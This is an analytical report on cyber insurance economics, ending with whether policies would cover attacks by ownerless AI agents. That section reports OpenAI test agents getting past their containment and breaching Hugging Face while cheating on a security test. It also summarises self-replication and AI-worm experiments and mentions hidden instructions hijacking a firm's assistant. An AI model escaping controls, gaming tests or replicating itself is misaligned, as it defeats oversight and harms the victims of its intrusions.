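Suppose 3,000 of an insurer's 10,000 customers use the same cloud provider, and each loses $1,000 an hour when it fails. Each policy covers only losses after the first 12 hours and has a $100,000 sublimit for supplier failures.

| Length of outage | Customers' total loss | Insurer pays | Insurer's share |
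|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | $45 million | $9 million | 20% |
| 36 hours | $108 million | $72 million | 67% |
| 10 days | $720 million | $300 million | 42% |

The waiting period removes most of the insurer's cost from a short outage, and the sublimit cuts its cost from a very long one by more than half. For outages of intermediate length, the insurer pays most of the loss. The ten-day outage would cost it nearly twice the $167 million in premiums that a portfolio of this size brought in in the earlier examples.

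Accumulation models do this kind of calculation for thousands of imagined events. The insurer enters its customers' size, industry and technology. The model simulates events such as a cloud failure or a malware outbreak, estimates which customers each would harm, and applies the policy terms. The insurer can then rank the simulated years by cost to find the loss it should expect to exceed once in, say, 200 years. Some analysts also estimate what a real event would have cost if it had lasted longer or hit more systems.

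Published loss estimates for extreme cyber events vary widely. Actuarial Review cites a 2017 Lloyd's estimate of $15 billion to $121 billion for an extreme cloud outage and a later Lloyd's figure of $3.5 trillion for a malicious attack. Chubb reports that the US Government Accountability Office estimated the loss from a single systemic event at $2.8 billion to $1 trillion. These are mostly losses to the economy, and insurers would pay only part of them.

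Estimates of how often such events happen differ just as much. According to Actuarial Review, Lloyd's expects its $3.5 trillion attack scenario to occur about once in 30 years. Henderson and colleagues estimated that a $200 billion event would happen about once in 206 years. Lloyd's used a broader measure of cost, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. After testing insurers against three cyber scenarios in 2022, Britain's insurance supervisor urged the industry to agree on how likely the extreme cases were.

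### Reinsurance that caps a year's claims

If a reinsurer pays half of every claim, the insurer's own half still has no ceiling. Insurers can add one with an "aggregate excess of loss" contract. The reinsurer starts paying once the insurer's total claims for the year pass an agreed amount, called the attachment point, and stops at an agreed maximum.

If the insurer in the example also has $100 million of ordinary claims in the year of the ten-day outage, its claims total $400 million. A contract that pays up to $200 million above an attachment point of $150 million would leave the insurer to pay $200 million, which is half the total but still more than its premiums.

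This contract pays out based on the insurer's total losses for the year, whatever their cause, so it protects against a long run of separate attacks as well as a single outage. The Royal Gazette's *Cyber cat price plunges after capacity oversupply* reports that the broker Gallagher Re found insurers increasingly buying it for both reasons. Prices and attachment points both fell at the January 2026 renewals, so reinsurers now charge less and start paying at a lower level of losses.

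Insurers pass on some of their risk by buying reinsurance, but often from the same few companies. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that the five largest reinsurers accounted for 62% of cyber premiums in 2025. A worldwide event would bring them claims from many insurers at once.

### Cyber catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Singh explains in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* that investors earn interest on the bonds but can lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. The insurer can then use that money to pay claims.

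A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, lists the first cyber bonds. Beazley raised $71.5 million privately in three stages during 2023. In November and December, AXIS raised $75 million, Chubb $150 million and Beazley another $140 million, each for two years. All of these bonds have an "indemnity, per occurrence" trigger, so they pay based on the insurer's own claims from a single event, once those claims pass an agreed threshold.

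That trigger limits their use against persistent attacks. A bond that covered single events costing more than $100 million would pay after the $300 million outage in the example, but would pay nothing if 3,000 unrelated attacks cost the same amount over a year.

Beazley's biggest cyber bond followed in December 2025, according to Artemis (2026), a site that tracks the market. It was for $300 million, about 2% of annual cyber premiums worldwide. In early 2026, Hannover Re arranged a $35 million deal for cloud outages, Reinsurance News reported. In late November 2026, Artemis listed a further $200 million in Beazley's series and put the whole catastrophe bond market, which mostly covers natural disasters, at $67.6 billion. Currat and colleagues describe cyber bonds as "largely untested" against systemic events.

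### What real outages have cost

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Newsmax's *Fortune 500 Firms to See $5.4B in CrowdStrike Losses* (2024) reports that Parametrix, a company that insures against outages, estimated losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, with insurers paying $540 million to $1.08 billion. Parametrix's chief executive estimated worldwide losses of about $15 billion, of which $1.5 billion to $3 billion was insured. By both estimates, insurance covered only 10 to 20% of the losses.

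Others thought insurers would pay less. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion, according to CFO Dive, and CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion. In *Reinsurers Can Withstand Preliminary Loss Estimates from CrowdStrike Incident*, the rating agency Fitch explained that the insured share was low because many victims had no cover, others had high retentions or sublimits, and waiting periods of 8 to 12 hours ruled out most claims for lost income.

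Amazon's cloud service failed on 20 October 2025 after two automated systems tried to update the same data at the same time. CyberCube put the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million. The outage lasted 15 to 16 hours, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*, so a customer with a 12-hour waiting period could claim for only three or four hours, unless its policy paid from the first hour. Ali's *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage* uses Moody's model to give a best estimate of $22 million for the United States alone, with a 95% chance that the loss was no more than $76 million. Nine days after the Amazon outage, a mistaken configuration change caused a smaller disruption to a Microsoft cloud network.

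Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November 2026, disrupting users in 74 countries, and took about 36 hours to recover fully. Bracewell reports that unusual traffic exposed a software defect that had been dormant since July. More than 80% of the servers in the gateway that connected users to the service then stopped responding. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated the insured loss at $300 million to $500 million, and the risk-modelling company Kovrr at up to $700 million. Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* reports that CyberCube expected less than $100 million, with $350 million as a cautious upper limit. Losses to the whole economy may have reached several billion dollars, according to finanzen.at's *Microsoft-Ausfall und die Folgen* (2026).

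| Event | Total economic loss | Insured loss | Insured loss as a share of a year's cyber premiums worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About $15 billion | $300 million to $3 billion | 2–20% |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Unclear | $38 million to $581 million | 0.3–4% |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Possibly several billion dollars | Under $100 million to $700 million | Under 1% to 5% |

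The waiting period did less to protect insurers from the Microsoft outage, because the outage lasted longer than most waiting periods. CyberCube's estimate is still low because most policies would pay only if they covered accidental failures at suppliers, and because many firms had switched to other ways of communicating. Customers also have to prove that they lost income rather than earned it later. The final bill could grow, because lawyers and accountants who missed deadlines without email may face claims from their clients.

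### What these events test

The CrowdStrike outage might be the largest single cyber insurance loss, CyberCube said in a report by Insurance Journal, though NotPetya had cost insurers more, mostly through property policies. CyberCube said the outage "does not come close to the destructive potential" that leading insurers hold capital against. It described the Amazon outage as a type of event insurers had "modeled, priced for, and underwritten", according to Claims Journal (2025). Beazley did not change its profit guidance after the CrowdStrike outage.

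These results support the models' treatment of short, accidental outages. Modellers can check their assumptions against such events, as Moody's did with the Amazon outage (Mican, *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk*). But none of the three events destroyed data on a large scale or lasted more than a few days for most victims. Guy Carpenter estimated that a ransomware attack through software as widely used as CrowdStrike's would have cost insurers $600 million to $2 billion, twice its estimate for the accident. Even that is far below the models' extreme scenarios. No event has exhausted the market's capital, so nobody knows whether those scenarios are too high or too low.

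Estimates for past events are also imprecise. The highest figure for CrowdStrike is ten times the lowest, and the range for the Amazon outage is even wider. Forecasts for an event that has never happened, such as a month-long failure of a major cloud provider, must be less certain.

Past insured losses may also be a poor guide to future ones because policies are becoming broader. Tom Dryden of the broker McGill and Partners told Business Insurance that cover for accidental failures at large technology suppliers had become common as insurers competed for customers. The same outage could therefore cost insurers more in a few years. Firms may also come to depend more on shared suppliers. In April 2026, CyberCube warned that firms' reliance on a few AI and cloud providers made correlated losses more likely, according to Insurance Times (2026).

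### Do the exclusions hollow out the product?

A firm's $3 million loss is just as large when 150 other firms are attacked in the same month, and recovery may be harder because the specialists who could help will be busy. A widespread-event exclusion can therefore remove cover when the firm needs it most, for a reason it can neither control nor predict. If the policy also excludes infrastructure failures, caps payouts for supplier failures and pays less for attacks that exploit old software flaws, the firm may be insured mainly against attacks that hit it alone.

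Chubb replies that separate terms for widespread events make the rest of the product sustainable. It compares them with earthquake cover, which property insurers often sell separately. It argues that customers can see the price and decide how much to buy, while clearer wording prevents lawsuits and lets insurers offer more cover overall. Insurers do save money by avoiding correlated losses. In the earlier example of 10,000 firms, correlated claims added $3,300 a year per firm to the insurer's cost of capital, and an insurer that avoided them could pass much of that saving on to its customers.

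Buyers seem to care about both price and cover. Currat and colleagues cite a 2024 Munich Re survey of more than 7,500 people in 15 countries, in which 33% gave price as a reason for not having cyber insurance, 21% said the cover was too limited and 19% did not trust it.

The insurers' reply is more convincing for Chubb's approach than for Houston Casualty's exclusion. A customer with a $2 million limit for widespread events knows the amount in advance and can pay for more, whereas one with the exclusion may learn only after an attack that it has no cover. Testing whether such clauses make the remaining cover cheaper would require prices for the same policy with and without them, but rate indexes such as Marsh's give only one figure for cyber insurance as a whole.

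## Would today's policies pay for an attack by an ownerless AI agent?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. This is probably the closest real example of an attack that nobody directed, although the agents had a known developer.

The agents were trying to cheat on a security test by finding its answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Roughly 700 of them took part over about two and a half days, according to a lawsuit described in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least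 one. They also obtained login credentials, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

The financial harm seems to have been small. Reuters found no reported damage from this incident or from similar ones at Anthropic and Meta. But the first descriptions were too mild. *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), published by the law firm Clyde & Co three days after OpenAI came forward, gives data theft as an example of what had not happened. OpenAI's technical report later disclosed the downloaded repositories.

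Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in. OpenAI says it connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, notified Hugging Face and went public the next day. So for at least four days, Hugging Face apparently faced an attacker with no known owner.

After that, there was a company, OpenAI, to hold responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power but did not sue (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). A nonprofit law group sued OpenAI in September (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*), and California's attorney general sued on 16 November. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has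 ruled on the state's claims.

Clyde & Co expect legal responsibility to stay with whoever develops, deploys or controls an AI agent. The victim of an attack by an ownerless agent might never find out who developed the agent, so the victim's own insurance would matter more.

### Does the attacker have to be human?

An insurer owes nothing until the event that triggers the policy has happened. Two published commentaries disagree on whether an attack by software alone would count, and neither quotes a policy. Stewarts, a law firm that handles insurance disputes, says typical cyber policies respond to unauthorised access, malicious code and denial-of-service attacks, "regardless of who or what the perpetrator is". Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, says most policies require an unauthorised human, or malicious code that a human deployed.

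The triggers in several published forms favour Stewarts:

- Chubb's form for small US businesses pays for the response to "any actual or reasonably suspected Network Security Failure".
- A Canadian policy from Beazley (2024) covers income lost because of "a Security Breach or System Failure".
- An older wording for hauliers, Kennco's *Hauliers Appendices C and D* (2019), describes computer security partly by what it should prevent, which includes "Unauthorised Access or Use", denial-of-service attacks and infection by malicious code.
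- An endorsement from Coalition (2024) counts an "AI security event" as a security failure, meaning that AI technology caused a computer system's security to fail.

The first three describe what happened to the policyholder's computers and don't mention who did it. Coalition's endorsement settles the point by naming AI as a possible cause. The company now says its base policy's definition of a security failure also includes AI-specific events.

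Rosanes's concern has some basis, because other parts of these forms do refer to people. Chubb's form defines cyber-terrorism as acts by "an individual or any group of individuals", which an ownerless agent is not, but that would matter only under clauses that depend on cyber-terrorism. Beazley's definitions and a 2026 endorsement from the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund, which insures lawyers, also mention "an unauthorized person". In both, the phrase helps define which notification laws the policy recognises and does not require a person to have caused the particular breach.

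A policyholder would find it harder to argue for cover if the policy defined unauthorised access as access by an unauthorised person. A program is not a person in ordinary legal usage, but courts usually read ambiguous clauses in the policyholder's favour. The insurer would also have to explain why customers should lose cover because the attacking program had kept running after the person behind it was gone.

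Coverage is less certain when an agent already has permission to be on the network. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a company that lets an autonomous system into its network to repair security flaws. The system then exploits a flaw, moves into connected systems and exposes sensitive data. No outsider broke in, and the company had authorised the system's initial access. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that cases are harder when there is no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of credentials.

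An ownerless agent could exploit the same gap from outside by sending hidden instructions to a firm's AI assistant, which might then use the access the firm had given it to leak the customer list. Leung and colleagues leave open whether such an attack counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". But an agent that breaks in through a software flaw or with stolen passwords should meet most cyber triggers.

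### A claim for stolen data and six lost days

Suppose an ownerless agent breaks into a wholesaler's network, copies its customer records and shuts down its ordering system for six days. The firm has a $5 million cyber policy with a $50,000 retention, and the policy covers lost income only after the first 12 hours. The firm loses $10,000 for every hour the system is down, or $1.44 million in all. It also spends $400,000 on investigators, lawyers and notification letters, and $300,000 on restoring data. Customers' legal claims cost another $600,000, bringing the firm's total loss to $2.74 million.

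Each part of the policy can have its own trigger. Under Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026), a British wording, the insurer pays data recovery costs only if they result directly from a security breach. The Canadian form covers lost income after either a security breach or a system failure. Beazley's definitions page allows response costs after an "actual or reasonably suspected" breach, so a firm that reasonably suspected a hacker should recover those costs even if the insurer later disputes what happened.

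The table combines these triggers. Its second and third columns assume that cover for customers' claims also requires a breach, and that the insurer wins the argument that an attack without a person is not a breach of any kind.

| | Security breach | System failure only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response costs | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Restoring data | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lost income after 12 hours | $1.32 million | $1.32 million | $0 |
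| Customers' claims | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Retention | −$50,000 | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| **Insurer pays** | **$2.57 million** | **$1.67 million** | **$350,000** |
| **Firm bears** | **$170,000** | **$1.07 million** | **$2.39 million** |

The first column shows the most likely result under the wordings quoted above. The third applies to an older policy without system-failure cover. If a policy has that cover, the insurer partly weakens its own case by arguing that nobody attacked the firm, because that makes the shutdown look more like an accident.

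The insurer could still rely on an exclusion, but the usual one for deliberate acts should not apply, because it concerns the policyholder's own conduct. Corvus's form, for example, refers to "The Insured's" wilful or malicious acts. The war exclusion should not apply either, because no state directs an ownerless agent.

Widespread-event clauses are a greater danger to the wholesaler, because copies of one agent could easily hit enough other customers to set off an exclusion like Houston Casualty's. The wholesaler would then lose nearly all its cover, even though the attack met the policy's trigger.

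If the agent came back, grouping the losses as one incident could also reduce the firm's payment. The standard US cyber form of 2021 treats incidents that arise from the same facts or circumstances as related, and dates them all to the first discovery, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2021). If the agent caused the same loss in three successive policy years, the insurer would owe $7.71 million for three separate incidents. If the incidents were related, all three would fall under the first year's policy, which has a $5 million limit. For thefts smaller than the retention, grouping helps the firm instead. To group the losses, the insurer would need evidence that the same agent was responsible each time, and the firm could reply that a break-in through a different flaw is a new set of facts.

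### A ransom demand from nobody

Suppose the agent also demands $500,000 for the key to the wholesaler's files. Beazley's British wording covers losses from an "Extortion Threat" first made against the firm during the policy period. That phrase does not specify who must make the threat, so a demand written by software could qualify.

The insurer's consent to a ransom would be harder to get. Kennco's wording requires prior written approval even for hiring security consultants to end a threat. Insurers also have to avoid payments to sanctioned people or groups. Negotiators can compare a known gang's name and payment addresses with earlier cases, but an ownerless agent may provide only a new address. In that case, nobody could establish whether the money was going to a sanctioned group.

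The insurer also needs to judge how likely payment is to produce a working key. If the key would restore the system three days sooner, it would save $720,000 of lost income, so a $500,000 payment makes financial sense only if the chance of receiving a working key is above about 69%. Gangs have some reason to deliver, because future victims won't pay a gang that cheats. An agent might have no such reason, or might have lost the key. It could also use the money to buy more computing power.

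An agent might ask for something other than money, such as access to the firm's servers. Such a payment might have no value under extortion cover, and the insurer would be unlikely to encourage it. The insurer would probably refuse to pay any ransom but would cover restoration and lost income. The wholesaler's position would then be about the same as in the table.

### Proving the cause without finding the attacker

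The wholesaler would have to prove that its security failed and that the failure caused its losses, which it could do with its own records. Hugging Face reviewed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions while containing the attack, according to The Next Web, and knew that an AI system was responsible before it knew whose system it was.

Proving that an agent had no owner would be much harder, because an ownerless agent looks the same to the victim as one whose owner is hiding. The wholesaler does not have to tell the two apart to meet the triggers quoted above. The difference would matter only for an exclusion that depends on the attacker's identity, and the insurer would have to prove that identity.

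Morgan Lewis advises firms to preserve logs of a system's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals. A firm can do that for its own AI, but for an outside agent it would have only the traces left on its network, unless it found a server where the agent had been running.

### When there is nobody to sue

The insurer would have little use for its right to recover what it had paid, because there would be no owner to pursue. If the wholesaler's attacker had been an agent with a known, solvent developer that settled for half, the insurer would have recovered about $1.29 million of the $2.57 million it had paid.

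Such recoveries could lower the premium. If one wholesaler in 200 suffered this loss each year, the insurer's expected payment would be $12,850 per policy, and the premium at a 60% target loss ratio would be about $21,400. If the insurer recovered half of every claim, the premium could fall to $10,700. But insurers recover very little from ransomware gangs either, so the lack of an owner to recover from would not by itself make ownerless agents more expensive to insure against than ordinary crime.

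Losses may be hard to recover even when the developer is known. Stewarts notes that showing an agent has "gone rogue" is unlikely to be enough, because a claimant generally has to show that the operator failed to take reasonable steps. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, adds that responsibility for an agent's harm is spread among those who designed it, supplied its data and set it up. The civil penalties California is seeking, $2,500 per violation, would not reimburse Hugging Face or its insurer. OpenAI had reportedly bought only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, but was considering using some of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds for lawsuits (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*).

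If the agent were ownerless, the insurer could look for somebody else at fault. Stewarts mentions the companies that provide the infrastructure for an attack. A cloud provider that ignored repeated warnings about the agent on its servers might be a plausible defendant. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would be a less plausible defendant if strangers had since modified it. If a court did hold the developer answerable, the agent would no longer be fully ownerless, and the insurer would be in the same position as Hugging Face's insurers.

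### AI exclusions and whose AI they concern

Insurers have begun adding AI exclusions, but mostly to policies that cover lawsuits against the policyholder. General liability insurance, for example, pays when others sue a firm for injuring them or damaging their property. Verisk's ISO unit, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for this coverage, effective January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions (professional mistakes) and fiduciary liability insurance.

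The table uses Verisk's summary of its forms, published in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

| Exclusion | Policy it changes | What it removes | Could it affect a firm attacked by an ownerless agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI | Possibly, if customers sue over their privacy |
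| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage | Only if its products or work then harm someone |
| Berkley PC 51380 | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, fiduciary | Claims arising from AI use, deployment or development | Possibly, if shareholders sue over weak security |

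None of these exclusions removes the wholesaler's cyber cover for restoring data or replacing lost income. They mainly protect insurers from claims about the policyholder's own AI, such as a chatbot that libels somebody.

These exclusions could still apply to some lawsuits against a victim, because they are not clearly limited to the victim's own AI. Verisk's summary refers to injury "arising out of" generative AI without specifying whose. Berkley's form extends to AI used "by any person or entity", according to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, an industry newsletter. Stewarts warns policyholders that, under such broad wording, any AI involvement in the chain of events might be enough to exclude a loss that the policy would otherwise cover.

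Suppose the wholesaler's shareholders sue its directors for neglecting security. Berkley's exclusion applies to the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as Afroze quotes it. The directors could argue that nobody was using or deploying an ownerless agent. But somebody must have developed it, or at least the model it runs on, so the insurer could rely on the word "development" alone. The directors' best answer would be that the lawsuit arises from poor security, regardless of what kind of software exploited it.

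Court cases help explain why insurers started with liability policies. In a September 2026 study, the research organisation RAND examined 249 generative AI lawsuits and found that 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models (summarised in Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings*). On the record so far, insurers therefore have far more reason to fear copyright claims against AI companies than claims from the victims of rogue agents.

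### Insurers that exclude, cover or say nothing

RAND divides insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them and those whose policies do neither. An insurer can be in different groups for different kinds of insurance. The first group includes Berkley and any insurer that adopts Verisk's ISO forms excluding AI losses. ISO wording appears in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the AI exclusions.

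The insurers that expressly cover AI mostly insure firms that build or use it. Munich Re covers poor model performance, biased results and copyright breaches, while AXA XL's endorsement is for companies developing their own AI. These products would do little for the wholesaler, which was attacked by an AI it neither built nor used. Coalition's endorsement is the most useful exception because it covers failures of the customer's security caused by AI.

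The largest group is silent on AI. RAND inferred its size by elimination, because filings don't record positions that insurers haven't taken. According to Hinton, the researchers concluded that silence preserves the possibility of cover but makes disputes more likely. Disputes are less of a problem for a victim's cyber claim than for a lawsuit over a firm's own AI, because a cyber policy that covers security breaches doesn't need to mention AI to cover a breach by an AI agent, just as it doesn't need to list every type of malware.

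Insurers may not charge for AI risks under "silent" policies, which neither explicitly cover nor exclude them. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from such policies and is "largely unpriced", according to a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), as described in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it benefits if firms and insurers worry about silent cover.

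### What a map of 1,430 positions shows

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The threats include "rogue agents" and "AI worms", which are close to ownerless agents, and more familiar problems such as deepfake fraud. For each pairing, three people judged from public material whether the product covered the threat, excluded it, left coverage unclear or had no public position.

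| Position | Pairings | Share of all pairings | Share of pairings with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | |

The 52.7% is based on what insurers advertise. The researchers recorded a threat as covered if a product page named it, without checking the contract, and they describe the figure as an upper limit. The 55 threats also overlap, and each counts equally however much it costs. The percentage is therefore not the chance that a claim would succeed.

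Berkley's broad form excludes 39 of the 55 threats in the study, while Verisk's forms exclude three. Verisk's figure is low partly because the researchers counted only threats that the published wording plainly excludes, and they expect the forms to exclude more in practice. None of the study's six groups of exclusions is specific to cyber policies, although the researchers say cyber insurers have been narrowing their wording in 2026.

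A companion study by some of the same researchers compared available insurance cover with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered "model drift", in which an AI system gradually becomes less accurate, but none of the incidents involved it. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent threat, but only three products covered it. Public reports miss many losses, so the comparison is weak evidence about costs, but it suggests that insurers have designed AI products more around what they can describe and sell than around what has happened most often.

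### What insurers say they are changing

Cyber insurers' public statements mostly suggest that they intend to keep covering AI attacks. Greg Eskins, who leads Marsh's cyber products worldwide, told Reuters that underwriters see the need for a product that covers such attacks. Reuters found that insurers were largely clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions.

Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, gave the most specific answer. She said that losses remain within a cyber policy if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". On that view, the wholesaler's claim should succeed, because stolen records and a halted ordering system are conventional consequences. QBE is also adding protection for particular AI exposures, but it did not tell Reuters which ones.

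Beazley said companies want AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it is developing new cover as risks emerge. Ryan Kratz, who heads MSIG's North American cyber business, committed to less, saying that insurers would have to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to find flaws and carry out attacks by itself. HSB, a Munich Re company that insures many small businesses, has argued for keeping AI-powered attacks within cyber insurance (Snape, 2026, *You can't really separate them*).

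These are statements to journalists, but a court would look at the policy. None of them mentions an agent without an owner, and the Reuters interviews took place before the surge in incidents in October. Insurers can also change their wording at each yearly renewal, so a firm covered today might not be covered next year.

Some in the industry are already discussing narrower exclusions. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that one would apply when a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. The second exclusion would not affect the wholesaler, but the first might remove its cover if the ownerless agent ran on a widely used model that the insurer could identify, even if the wholesaler had never used that model.

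## Would losses from ownerless AI agents stay insurable?

Most cyber policies would probably pay for a single break-in by an ownerless AI agent. But insurers can change their prices and wording every year, so lasting cover would depend on how many such attacks occurred and how many customers they hit at once. Insurers have no claims data on either point, because there appears to be no documented case of an AI agent that has kept itself running on the open internet with nobody controlling it. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory tests.

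### Can AI agents keep themselves going?

The scenario comes from a November 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The analysis describes how AI agents outside human control could copy themselves and then cause harm.

Such an agent would have to obtain computers to run on, install a working copy of itself there and keep its access. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested these abilities separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The leading models were consistently good at obtaining computers but struggled to copy themselves onto them and keep their access. Success rates on the institute's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions,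 and had no evidence of any trying to replicate spontaneously. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judged that combining all the necessary abilities, over long periods and in the real world, was "beyond current systems".

Results later in 2026 were stronger. In May, Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which tested whether models could break into other computers and start copies of themselves there. In a year, the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6% to 81%, and that of OpenAI's from 0% to 33%, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm released into an isolated test network in June. The AI model driving it needed only one graphics processor, and the worm spread by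 itself across different kinds of machines. Individual attempts to break in often failed, but other copies kept trying until one succeeded.

In October, Anthropic reported on whether AI could run on badly secured household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Its researchers ran one model across 15 cheap TV boxes, though slowly. Small models could manage many of the steps needed to replicate themselves but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 was the only downloadable model in the tests to complete it, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* (2026). The models that succeeded needed separate computing equipment, and the devices were easier to get into than they would be in practice. Anthropic roughly projected that small models could replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past pace. "We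 don’t yet have a full rogue replicator," its researchers wrote, as quoted in Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*. Anthropic sells access to its own models and competes with downloadable ones, so it has a commercial reason to stress their dangers.

A review published the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative. It considered two 2025 studies with conflicting findings. No agent in either study sustained itself through a realistic chain of obstacles, including obtaining resources, avoiding detection and growing. The 2026 experiments demonstrate part of that chain, but only under test conditions.

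Stray agents found in the real world have so far turned out to have owners. In October, volunteer researchers found a fleet of agents probing a Chinese mapping service to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. The agents ran on the cloud platform of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, which confirmed that they came from tests of other firms' models, according to Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*. The researchers suspected that more such fleets were running undiscovered. So for some time, insurers may mostly deal with agents whose owners are unknown or unaware of what the agents are doing.

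Anthropic's researchers do not know what form a real replicator would take, but they suggest it could be a slow "digital slime mold" spread over insecure devices, or a strong hacking model that quickly breaks into data centres. Insurers would see the slow kind as ordinary crime, while the fast kind could cause a catastrophe.

### Why insurers might cope

Many small, scattered attacks would be expensive but predictable. In the earlier example of 10,000 firms, suppose ownerless agents raise each firm's chance of a claim from 5% to 8% and the claims stay independent. At a target loss ratio of 60%, each firm's premium rises from $16,700 to $26,700.

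The insurer would have one bad year, with $160 million in claims against $167 million in premiums, before it could raise its prices at renewal, as insurers did after the ransomware surge.

Insurers could also ask for better defences. William Altman of the modelling firm CyberCube says in Snape's *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* that AI "does not introduce entirely new weaknesses; it amplifies existing ones". If he is right, the controls that insurers already require should work against ownerless agents too. Controls that prevented a quarter of the claims in the example would cut the premium to $20,000, saving each firm $6,700 a year to put towards the cost of the controls.

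Some requirements would be new. According to CyberCube, insurers are starting to check how much access a customer's own AI agents have, what stops them from deleting data, and whether anyone would notice odd behaviour. These checks would limit the damage if an outside agent hijacked a firm's AI assistant, because it could do only what the assistant could do. According to Insurance Times, Altman also expects quick recovery to matter more than prevention for lost income, because AI shortens the time between a break-in and a shutdown.

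Anthropic expects self-replicating agents to spread slowly because they would depend on poor hardware. Copies of one program would also share its flaws, so a defence that stopped one copy could stop most of them. Ransomware gangs use more varied methods, so a fix that defeats one gang may not stop another.

Insurance economist Martin Eling thinks insurers can manage AI-enabled cyber incidents with careful policies. He considers failures that hit many organisations at once, and losses with unclear responsibility, much harder to insure, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Unclear responsibility matters less for a victim's own cyber policy, which usually pays even if no one identifies the attacker.

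### What copies of one agent would change

Criminal gangs differ in their skills, tools and choice of victims, which keeps their attacks fairly independent. Copies of one AI model would have the same skills and tend to pick the same kinds of target.

Ownerless agents would probably run on very few models. A company such as OpenAI could cut off an agent that relied on its hosted model, so an agent that lasted would need a downloadable model capable of replicating itself. Only one downloadable model passed Anthropic's full test. If the first ownerless agents all used that model or its successor, an improved version could make many of them more dangerous at once. Agents might also tell one another about a newly discovered flaw, and thousands of copies could then exploit it in the same week.

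Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that AI is becoming harder to insure. Their report deals mainly with agents that businesses use on purpose, but several of its arguments apply to attackers. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, and his co-authors include people from the insurer QBE, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to PYMNTS, some in the industry call AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

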